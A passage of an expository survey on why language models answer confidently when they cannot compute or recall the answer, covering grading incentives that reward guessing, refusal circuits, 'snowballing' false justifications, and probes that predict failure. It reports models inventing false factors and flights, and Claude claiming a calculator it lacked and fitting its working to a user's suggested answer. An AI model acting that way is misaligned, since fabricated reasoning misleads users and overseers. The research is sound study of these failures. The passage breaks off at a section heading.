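In theory, post-training could teach a model to express doubt when its knowledge or computation runs out. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice if it has even a tiny chance of being right. In the invented multiplication example, a guess would score 0.0078 points on average and "I don't know" would score zero.

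Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an unhelpful reply may score lower than a fair one with factual errors. If two models know the same amount, the one that always guesses will therefore rank above the one that admits its uncertainty. They propose penalizing wrong answers to remove this advantage.

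The same incentive can affect reasoning models and models that search the web. When their reasoning or search fails to produce a reliable answer, guessing still has a better expected score than admitting failure.

The theory is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues' paper doesn't include an experiment showing that a change in grading made a model more willing to express doubt. The paper names both a lack of ability and the incentive to guess as causes but, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, doesn't separate them empirically, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. To separate them, the 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model's ability should be about the same on both, but an honest reply would be different.

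The proof about pretraining may also explain little about arithmetic. Most random eight-digit numbers are obviously wrong as answers to 4,837 × 6,259 because their first or last digits don't fit. The model in the invented example would easily reject them, so it would do very well on the recognition test. If every eight-digit number except the correct answer counts as a plausible error, and wrong digits in each place are equally likely, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 0.4%. The model would get the product wrong more than 99% of the time, which is consistent with that minimum, but the formula leaves nearly all of those errors unexplained.

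The grading explains why a model writes 30,619,283 instead of "I don't know", but not why it leaves out "this may be wrong". A correct answer would normally earn the same point with or without that caveat. Something else must favour the unqualified answer, and one candidate is the way people usually write.

Another possible cause is the reward model, a separate network that many developers use to score replies during post-training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if this network gives more weight to confidence and length than to accuracy, the language model will learn to invent detailed answers. The paper also lists rewards for confident replies among the causes of overconfidence. Such rewards would explain the missing warning more directly than right-or-wrong grading does.

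Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" treat a product with one wrong digit the same as a wildly wrong one. The categories also leave out many other ways to express doubt, such as giving less detail or asking a question. For a long product, "about 30 million" would be true and useful, but a test that requires the exact number would mark it wrong.

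### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Some models learn to decline questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used circuit tracing, a method for following how features inside the model influence each other and the output. Features are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts.

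Claude declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic describes as counter-intuitive in its own summary. The researchers had expected the model to answer unless it had a reason to decline. Features that represent a familiar person or thing suppress the refusal and let the model answer. When a name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model says it can't answer.

This mechanism can fail because a model may recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the familiar-name features sometimes override the refusal when they shouldn't. The model then answers even though it may not know the fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and confirmed by intervening on them that they affect the model's behaviour.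 This is evidence from a second model that familiarity helps determine whether a model answers.

It is much less clear whether models have an equivalent mechanism for questions that need too much computation. The evidence about familiar names doesn't show that a model also estimates how many steps a question needs, or that such an estimate could trigger a refusal.

If familiarity is the main signal that switches off a refusal, over-budget tasks would be especially likely to switch it off. The digits and multiplication sign in "4,837 × 6,259" are familiar because they are so common in training text. In a two-hop question about the author of *Frankenstein*, the book is famous and the model may have learned both of the facts it needs. The refusal would then be switched off even though the model cannot combine those facts in one pass. This conjecture fits the confident wrong answers in the earlier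 experiments, but many of those experiments told the model to give only an answer, which could also have suppressed a warning.

A model could learn to warn of likely failure despite the limit on its per-token computation. The prompt shows the number of digits in a multiplication problem or disks in a puzzle, and the model could learn to associate large values with failure. It would have to learn this for its own abilities, because human text mostly reflects what is difficult for people with paper, calculators and time. It would also need to consider whether it can write out its working or use a tool, since it may be unable to multiply two numbers directly but do so easily with a calculator.

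Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing the features active during short and long multiplications. If some features respond to the size of the calculation, strengthening them should make the model more likely to decline. If the model still gave a number, it might represent the difficulty but not have learned to decline in response.

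## How a wrong first answer is then justified

When a chatbot explains a wrong answer, the explanation can be false too. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked about 13 in a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that it is not a factor of 9677.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this pattern "snowballing". A model makes a false claim, then supports it with other false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately.

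### How one token leads to a false proof

Chatbots tend to answer a yes/no question as people usually do, with the verdict first and the reasons afterwards. The verdict is then the first token of the reply, so the model has a single forward pass to work it out. Someone checking by hand whether 9677 is prime would try dividing it by each of the 25 primes up to its square root, about 98.4.

After writing "No", the model has to continue a reply that denies 9677 is prime, and the natural continuation is a pair of factors. But 9677 is prime, so any pair it writes is wrong.

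The model could still take its answer back, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do so in a few cases. In an expanded version of the study, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is rare because people correct their mistakes before they publish, so the training text contains few examples of a writer withdrawing a claim halfway through.

The paper prints three of GPT-4's false factorisations: 13 × 745 for 9677, 3 × 3577 for 10,733 and 13 × 751 for 9791. Each product is within 30 of the target but has the wrong last digit, so these errors are easier to catch than the wrong products in the multiplication experiments, which usually had the correct last digit.

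An answer can also go wrong after its first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the step where each began its answer. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinated outputs, the correct answer had at least a 20% probability at that step. In about four-fifths of those cases, the most probable token was a correct start to the answer, and the error came later.

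### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in April and May 2023 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (all of them were);
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had);
- whether a series of flights led from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities (none did).

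The models were free to hedge or to work through the problem before answering, unlike in many of the earlier experiments, but they seldom did. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. On average, GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT got 39.87%, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer.

The researchers then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 had written, for example, that John P. Hale was a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the new conversation, it answered that Hale went to Bowdoin College.

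| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers (%) | ChatGPT: false claims recognised (%) | GPT-4: wrong answers (%) | GPT-4: false claims recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 74.3 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 96.6 | 88.4 | 94.3 |
| Average | 60.13 | 67.37 | 83.40 | 87.03 |

For ChatGPT on senators, the paper's count of 98 out of 153 gives 64.1%, slightly below the printed figure. ChatGPT recognised barely a third of its false factors as wrong, so ignorance could explain most of its false factorisations.

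The flight answers show most clearly how a model supports a wrong answer with an invented fact. In one case, GPT-4 answered that there was a route from city F to city I and gave five flights. Four of them were on the list in the problem. The fifth, from K to G, was invented, and it joined two groups of cities that the listed flights did not connect. When asked separately about K to G, GPT-4 answered that there was no such flight.

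Zhang and colleagues chose questions about primes and flights because, citing the TC0 theorem, they expected that a model could not solve them in one forward pass. But as with short multiplications, the inputs are too small for the theorem to explain the errors. No route on the flight maps is longer than two flights, and there are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large model to memorise.

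### One correct answer per set

GPT-4 scored an average of 16.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have leaned towards the wrong answer in each set. The researchers deliberately gave all the questions in each set the same correct answer, so that a wrong answer would have to include a claim they could check. But this design cannot distinguish a model that is unable to do the task from one that favours "No" on any question about primes.

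Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested GPT-4 on the 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, which have smaller factors. When asked for only a yes or no, the March 2023 version got 59.6% right and the June version 51.0%, both close to guessing. With a prompt to think step by step, the March version reached 84.0%. The June version usually did not follow that instruction, called 98.7% of the numbers composite and scored 51.1%. On the primes alone, GPT-4's score would seem to have fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures given in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

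Even the 84.0% may overstate what the March version could do. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so they are much easier to spot. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a similar test with 500 composites that had no factor below 30, and the March version called almost all of them prime. GPT-4 also sometimes left the calculations out of its written working. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

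The same weakness affects the second stage of the snowballing experiment. The correct reply to a question about a false factor, such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?", is always "No". A model that favoured "No" would deny that the number was prime and then, by rejecting the factor, appear to recognise its mistake. This bias could account for GPT-4's 92.5% on primes, but not for its results on the other two sets, where it first said "Yes" and later rejected its own claim. Those results are better evidence for snowballing, and they hold whether the first answer came from bias or from a failed calculation.

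A rerun in March 2024 fits the suspicion about primes. GPT-4 answered that 494 of the 500 numbers were not prime, although it did better than before on the flight and senator questions.

A wrong first token doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-3.5 whether 17,077 is prime. It began with "No", went through some possible divisors and correctly concluded that the number is prime.

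### Asking for the working first

If the errors start when a model commits to an answer too early, delaying the answer should reduce them. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, average error rates fell from 60.13% to 9.40% for ChatGPT and from 83.40% to 3.87% for GPT-4, and both models answered every senator question correctly.

The remaining errors still tended to snowball. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then used the invented flight in its route. GPT-4 made 58 errors with this prompt, and in 55 of them it could recognise the false claim when asked separately. The paper reports this as a snowballing rate of 94.90%, but the rate applies to very few replies.

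Step-by-step prompting did not work for every model. In the 2024 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B, which they found could identify 94% of its own false claims. The prompting left its average error rate at about 67% and raised its error rate on primes from 49.6% to 73.4%.

It also worked badly on questions with several parts. Zhang and colleagues put three numbers, all meant to be prime, into each question and asked whether any of them was not prime. GPT-4 got 70.4% of these questions wrong, compared with the roughly 21% expected if it had failed on each number independently at its earlier rate of 7.4%. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, because the sample question in the paper includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. Across the three kinds of multi-part question, the average error rate was 56.87% for GPT-4 and 60.20% for GPT-3.5. The researchers read the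 replies and found that the models had again committed to an answer too early.

Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. More random sampling left the error rates about the same. Beam search keeps several candidate replies going at once, so a reply that starts with a less likely token can still be chosen. With beam search, Llama 2 made fewer mistakes on primes and more on senators, and its average error rate did not change.

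### Working that the model did not do

Writing out the steps can protect a model against an early guess only if it derives its answer from those steps. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku writes about a calculation with the model's internal computation.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, some features estimate that the sum is near 92. Others work out the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

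The answer is right and the explanation is a valid way to reach it, so nobody reading the reply would see a problem. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shapes the circuits that do the adding. An explanation that describes carrying is therefore poor evidence that the model added that way.

The gap between a model's explanation and its actual computation is more serious when the task exceeds what the model can compute per token. The researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. Claude wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and gave a value. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the features they could trace and concluded that Claude was probably guessing.

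In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Claude had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. Its features divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, the value that would lead to the user's answer, and Claude wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to match it.

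In an easier version of the test, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can compute internally. It calculated the root of 64 and reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested. Claude invented working when the step was too hard, which is also when a reader most needs to see the real working.

These are a few chosen examples from one 2024 model. Circuit tracing gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method studies a simplified copy of the model, then checks the main findings by changing features in the original. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why Claude used the user's answer. In the calculator case, Lindsey and colleagues cannot rule out a calculation that their method misses. For instance, Claude might have favoured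 some digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

### Models that reason before they answer

Zhang and colleagues identified one cause as the model giving its verdict in the first token. Reasoning models remove this cause by default because they write their working first. Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models stopped repeating the errors in their earlier answers once reasoning was turned on. But a model can still settle on an answer early in its reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning may only justify that answer.

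Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. It often jumped to a high level in a single step, long before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Pages of apparent checking may therefore have had no influence on the answer.

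In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to use a tool. They could sometimes read the decision from a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. By altering those activations, they reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The models then often justified the reversed decision in their reasoning instead of resisting it. This is close to snowballing, but it starts from an internal state rather than a written "No", and a decision to use a tool need not be a mistake.

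The opposite failure also occurs, where a model reasons its way to one answer and then gives another. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model that was asked who founded a band called the Red Hot Peppers. Its reasoning arrived at Freddie Keppard, with some doubt, but its final answer was Fred Hager.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a clear case of reasoning that fails to correct a bad first idea. Jo told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Over 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear choice in the other six. With reasoning on, it still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions given with the question.

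Reasoning did not reduce the rate of wrong answers when Jo set the limit at 4,096 tokens. It had seemed to help with a limit of 1,024, where the rate was as low as 45% under some instructions, but many of those runs were cut off before the model gave an answer.

The car-wash question needs very little computation, so a limit on computation is unlikely to be the cause. The result also comes from one question put to one small model. In one run, the reasoning compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but it never settled where the car was and ended by recommending walking.

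## Signals of coming failure inside the model

Noticing that two numbers have nine digits each is far easier than working out the 81 one-digit products needed to multiply them. A model could therefore learn to predict that it will fail without getting any closer to the answer.

Problem size alone can predict wrong answers very well. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 400 products of numbers with two to five digits. A warning for numbers of four or more digits would have flagged 194 of the 237 wrong answers and only 6 of the 163 correct ones.

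Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On GPT-4's 400 products, using the number of digits as the detector gives an AUROC of about 0.95. On the three-digit products alone it gives exactly 0.5, because they all have the same number of digits and every comparison is a tie. A detector can therefore score very well on a mix of easy and hard problems without measuring anything about how a particular calculation is going.

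### When size does not reveal difficulty

The product 500,000,000 × 200,000,000 contains two nine-digit numbers, but it takes only one one-digit product and some counting of zeros. Models tend to get the carry wrong in columns that add up to 9 or 10, and two sums of 50-digit numbers can look alike even though one has many such columns and the other has none. In Tower of Hanoi, going from eight disks to nine changes one character of the prompt but roughly doubles the number of moves.

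Larger problems are sometimes easier. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better at River Crossing with 100 pairs and a bigger boat than with four or five pairs.

Failures on factual questions are even harder to predict from the question alone. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two numerical facts but could rarely name the element whose atomic number was their sum, although the second kind of question is barely longer. To predict that failure, a detector needs information about the task's structure and about what this particular model can do.

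### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. To build one that predicts failure, researchers first run the model on thousands of questions and record which ones it gets right. For each question they also save the vector h at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. They then fit a list of weights w, one for each number in h, so that

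predicted chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

is high for the questions the model got right and low for the others. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The language model itself does not change. The researchers choose the layer and position on one set of questions and measure the probe's accuracy on another.

Running such a probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, it would take 5,376 multiplications, compared with about 54 billion operations for a single token.

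### Predicting success on maths and programming problems

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on small Qwen models for maths and code, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The questions came from school word problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH, AIME and AMC) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench). They sampled 5 answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B and 50 from the smaller models.

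The AMC problems also come with a difficulty score based on how well secondary school students did on them. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict this human difficulty score and another to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems. They compared the probes with two predictors that use only the question's text, one based on its words and the other on its length. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor puts the problems in exactly the right order and 0 means its order is unrelated to the right one.

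| Predictor | Human difficulty, all models | Own success, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Own success, GPT-OSS low | Own success, GPT-OSS medium | Own success, GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words in the question | 0.72–0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predict what students find hard much more accurately than what the model will get wrong. This fits the suggestion that models learn mostly about human difficulty from human text. The two signals are still distinct, because the success probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did.

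Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would succeed. For GPT-OSS-20B, they counted a maths problem as a success if the most common of the model's five answers was right.

| GPT-OSS-20B reasoning | Correct (%) | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, words | AUROC, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
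| High | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, its accuracy rose and the linear probe's predictions got worse. This would be expected if success depends increasingly on what happens during the reasoning, since the probe uses only activations from the end of the prompt. But a small neural network trained on the same activations recovered most of the loss, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. This evidence is not very strong, because when the researchers used the same type of network to predict success rates on the AMC problems, its correlation at high reasoning was only 0.11.

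The probes did not always predict success better than simple features of the question's text. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always wrote its most probable token, question length had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. On programming tasks, the words in the question predicted the DeepSeek model's success about as well as the probe did (0.83 against 0.81).

The researchers then used the probes to decide which model should answer each question. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

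predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much saving money matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a small model has a 90% chance of success at a cost of 0.1 while a large one has a 95% chance at a cost of 1. The small model scores 0.89 and the large one 0.85, so the question goes to the small model. If the small model's chance were 40%, the question would go to the large one.

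On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched the best model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. The paper reports a 37% saving, but its printed costs give 34%. On GSM8K the saving was larger but didn't require a router, because the small Qwen maths model alone was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at a seventh of the price. The researchers tried a range of values for λ, so a developer who has to fix it in advance may save less.

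All this concerns difficulty in general. The models could write out their working, so a failure might come from a misread question or a bad idea as easily as from a step that needed too much computation.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of four reasoning models at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy which contest problems each model would solve. Predictions based only on which contest a problem came from were 63% to 67% accurate, and those based on features of the text, such as length and notation, were 56% to 72% accurate.

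With only about 120 contest problems, a test set of one fifth contains about 24. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K alone, accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%, depending on the model and classifier. On programming tasks it was between 77% and 94%. They suggest that the text of a programming problem reveals less about its difficulty, and they acknowledge that their signal may partly reflect general difficulty.

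### Separating difficulty from the course of the reasoning

A probe might predict failure because the question is hard, or because something is going wrong in that particular attempt. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to distinguish the two using Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs its 48 layers several times, normally four, before writing each token, which gives it more serial depth per token than a standard model with the same layers.

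The questions were small logic puzzles with a few facts, a few rules and a statement to mark as true, false or unknown. Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and excluded any attempt that had already stated an answer. The baseline was the model's confidence in those tokens, measured by their average and lowest log-probability, and its AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than guessing. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.758.

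Much of this gain disappeared with a better baseline. A baseline using only the number of proof steps and the prompt length scored 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline. On these questions, the baseline scored 0.681, the activations alone scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% interval that just includes zero.

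A better text-based predictor also matched the probe. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict success from the same 48 tokens, and it reached 0.770 on the first set of questions. A second fine-tuned text model reached only 0.552, and DeBERTa itself dropped to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each attempt by its first answer instead of its last. The visible text therefore contains much of the information, though not every text model can extract it.

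Comparing two attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty. On the second set of questions, the probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detects something about the attempt itself. It may be detecting how soon the attempt states its answer. In most pairs the wrong attempt did so earlier, and in the rest the probe did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on the words of the same 48 tokens got 75%. The result also comes from one kind of puzzle and one version of the model. On GSM8K, and with another version of Ouro, the probe's scores were too close to chance to be conclusive.

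Looped models allow a more direct test of whether a question needs extra computation, because researchers can change how many times the layers run. Kirin gave Ouro two attempts at each of 50 logic questions. Ouro solved 38% with one loop and 84% with two, although the one-loop score may be low partly because the model had trained with four. Kirin then trained a probe on the prompt to predict the fewest loops each question needed, and gave extra loops to the questions the probe selected. This did no better than assigning the same number of extra loops at random. The test could have missed a modest benefit because it used so few questions, but it does suggest that a probe for difficulty can't be assumed to identify which questions need more computation.

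### Signals on direct answers

Direct answers are closer to the case where a problem exceeds the model's per-token computation, because the model has no written intermediate steps to use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, before it wrote the hundreds digit, the first digit of its answer.

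The researchers trained one probe to read the hundreds digit that the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. Both probes were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. A detector predicted an error when the two disagreed. Most detectors of this type reached over 90% accuracy on a set of sums where guessing would give 50%.

A probe that reads the correct digit might have learned to add the inputs itself. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where they could already read the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes couldn't read the correct sum until much later layers. The researchers conclude that by those later layers the model has usually worked out part of the right answer, in a noisy form that the probe can clean up.

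If so, the model had done most of the computation and then failed to turn it into the right token, so these are not over-budget errors in the strict sense. The researchers examined addition and subtraction but not multiplication, where the middle digits of a long product may be absent from the activations.

In the first task of *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises, answering only YES or NO. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were false. A probe on its activations separated true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the gap between the model's own scores for YES and NO separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. The gap was smaller for false conclusions, but YES always scored higher. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy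 from 50% to 81%.

The second task needed more steps in sequence. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, such as three units left and then two up, and the model has to say whether it ends at a given point. Every false end point was the true end point of some other path, so the answer could not be inferred from the point alone. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.70 and the gap between YES and NO reached 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, they fell to 0.58 and 0.54, so there was almost no hidden answer to detect.

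The long paths require more computation than the model can do per token, and they show that a probe can recover little of the right answer when the model hasn't computed it. A probe for coming failure could still work, because the number of moves is clear from the prompt, but Villuri and colleagues did not train one. The best evidence that the model keeps the information such a probe would need comes from Dai and Fan, who found an estimate of the count in an early layer that kept rising beyond what the model could count. A detector could compare that estimate with the model's known counting limit.

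### Uncertainty in the digits

A detector can also use the probabilities from which the software picks each token. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. In the invented example of 4,837 × 6,259, if the wrong digits share the remaining probability equally, the entropy is about 0.08 at the ends of the product, where the model was nearly certain, and 2.15 in the middle.

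Real models show a similar contrast, though not always where expected. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two Llama 2 models on 592 × 392 = 232,064. Both predicted the first digit confidently and correctly. They wrote the correct last digit in about 20% of samples, even though it depends only on 2 × 2.

*Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that the model's average entropy was about 0.03 on the kinds of long addition it handled reliably. When the way numbers were split into tokens made one digit hard to determine, the model's prediction for the token with that digit was uncertain even when it was correct. When the model got such a token wrong, the correct token was among its five most probable about half the time.

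A detector that averages entropy over a whole reply can miss a few very uncertain tokens. If four digits each have an entropy of 2.15 and the rest of a 200-token reply is certain, the average is only 0.04. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) therefore uses the highest entropy on any number the model computes, which also keeps uncertainty about wording out of the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe with six such signals, including the average entropy, the highest entropy and the lowest probability of any top token.

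Entropy cannot detect errors that the model makes confidently. It also provides little information about early reasoning, since token confidence in the logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Getting a different answer when asking the same question again would be a strong hint that the model was guessing, and this check needs no access to the model's internals. In the invented multiplication example, two sampled products would match only about once in 2,500 tries if the probabilities didn't depend on the earlier digits.

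The method works less well when the model keeps making the same mistake, as Qwen3-8B did on the car-wash question.

Results on reasoning tasks are mixed. Kirin built a baseline from the agreement, length and confidence of four finished answers to each question, along with features of the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust. Zhang and colleagues had much less success with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. On GPT-OSS-20B, it flagged 29% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones, which is slightly worse than flagging answers at random. A different cut-off might have helped.

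Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed, and it gives a warning only after the model has written several complete answers. A probe on the prompt can estimate the chance of failure before the first token, early enough to stop the attempt or send the question elsewhere.

### Self-knowledge or features of the question

A probe that predicts a model's failures might detect information found only in that model's activations, such as signs of a failed attempt to recall a fact, or it might detect the kind of question on which models fail. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. They trained every probe on the record of successes and failures of the model whose success it had to predict.

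On ordinary test sets, the other models' activations worked about as well as the model's own. This may be because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so the researchers also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In that test, a model's own activations had an advantage of roughly 5% on factual questions but none on maths at any layer.

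For arithmetic and other calculations, then, probes probably detect features of the question that any competent model represents. This makes "self-knowledge" a misleading name for the signal, but it also means that a developer could train a separate model to predict the failures of a model whose activations are secret.

The maths problems in this study again tested general difficulty. A model's own activations might matter more on two-hop questions, where success depends on how that model has stored particular facts. Ashuach and colleagues included HotpotQA, whose questions often need several facts, but treated it as a test of recall.

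### Whether a probe works on new tasks

A warning system would have to work on tasks it was not trained on. The arithmetic probes did this well across a narrow range of tasks. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the addition steps of GSM8K word problems without retraining, nearly as good as probes trained on those steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and tested them on GSM8K and AIME. The classifiers identified between 90.5% and 100% of the questions the models got wrong. But these percentages do not account for false alarms, so a classifier that predicted failure on every question would score 100%. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether their maths probes work on code.

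Even a probe that transfers may be detecting the model's own judgement of an answer instead of whether the answer is right, because the model usually judges right answers to be right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where judgement and correctness conflict, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The part of the signal that transferred most reliably between subjects followed the model's judgement.

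A probe that detects whether a model would endorse its own answer may rate a false product as safe if the model would endorse it. This is a serious weakness for catching confident wrong answers. A probe that detects the size of the problem avoids this error, but it has to be fitted to each model's limits, because four-digit products are a danger sign for GPT-5.2 but routine for GPT-5.5.

### Whether the model uses the signal

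A probe can read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. They have done this for the features that represent familiar names, and found that these features affect whether a model declines to answer.

There is little equivalent evidence for difficulty. Kirin chose directions in Ouro's activations in seven ways, most of them based on probes that predict success, and pushed the activations along those directions as the model wrote. This changed the model's outputs, but its accuracy did not consistently improve. The tests were small and measured accuracy, so they do not show whether a similar push could make a model warn the user.

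The models that Zhang and colleagues tested never declined a contest problem on their own, even though a classifier could identify nearly all the problems the models would fail.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, including many that it could solve easily. The pattern became stronger at higher reasoning settings. The model's representation of human difficulty may influence how long it reasons, though the study reports only a correlation. Longer reasoning therefore does not always mean that the model is about to fail.

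## What models say when asked about their own limits

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is likely to be right. For example, a user can ask whether the model can multiply 4,837 by 6,259 before asking it to do so. After it answers, the user can ask how sure it is, or paste the answer into a new conversation and ask whether it is correct.

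### Before the attempt, after it, and in a new conversation

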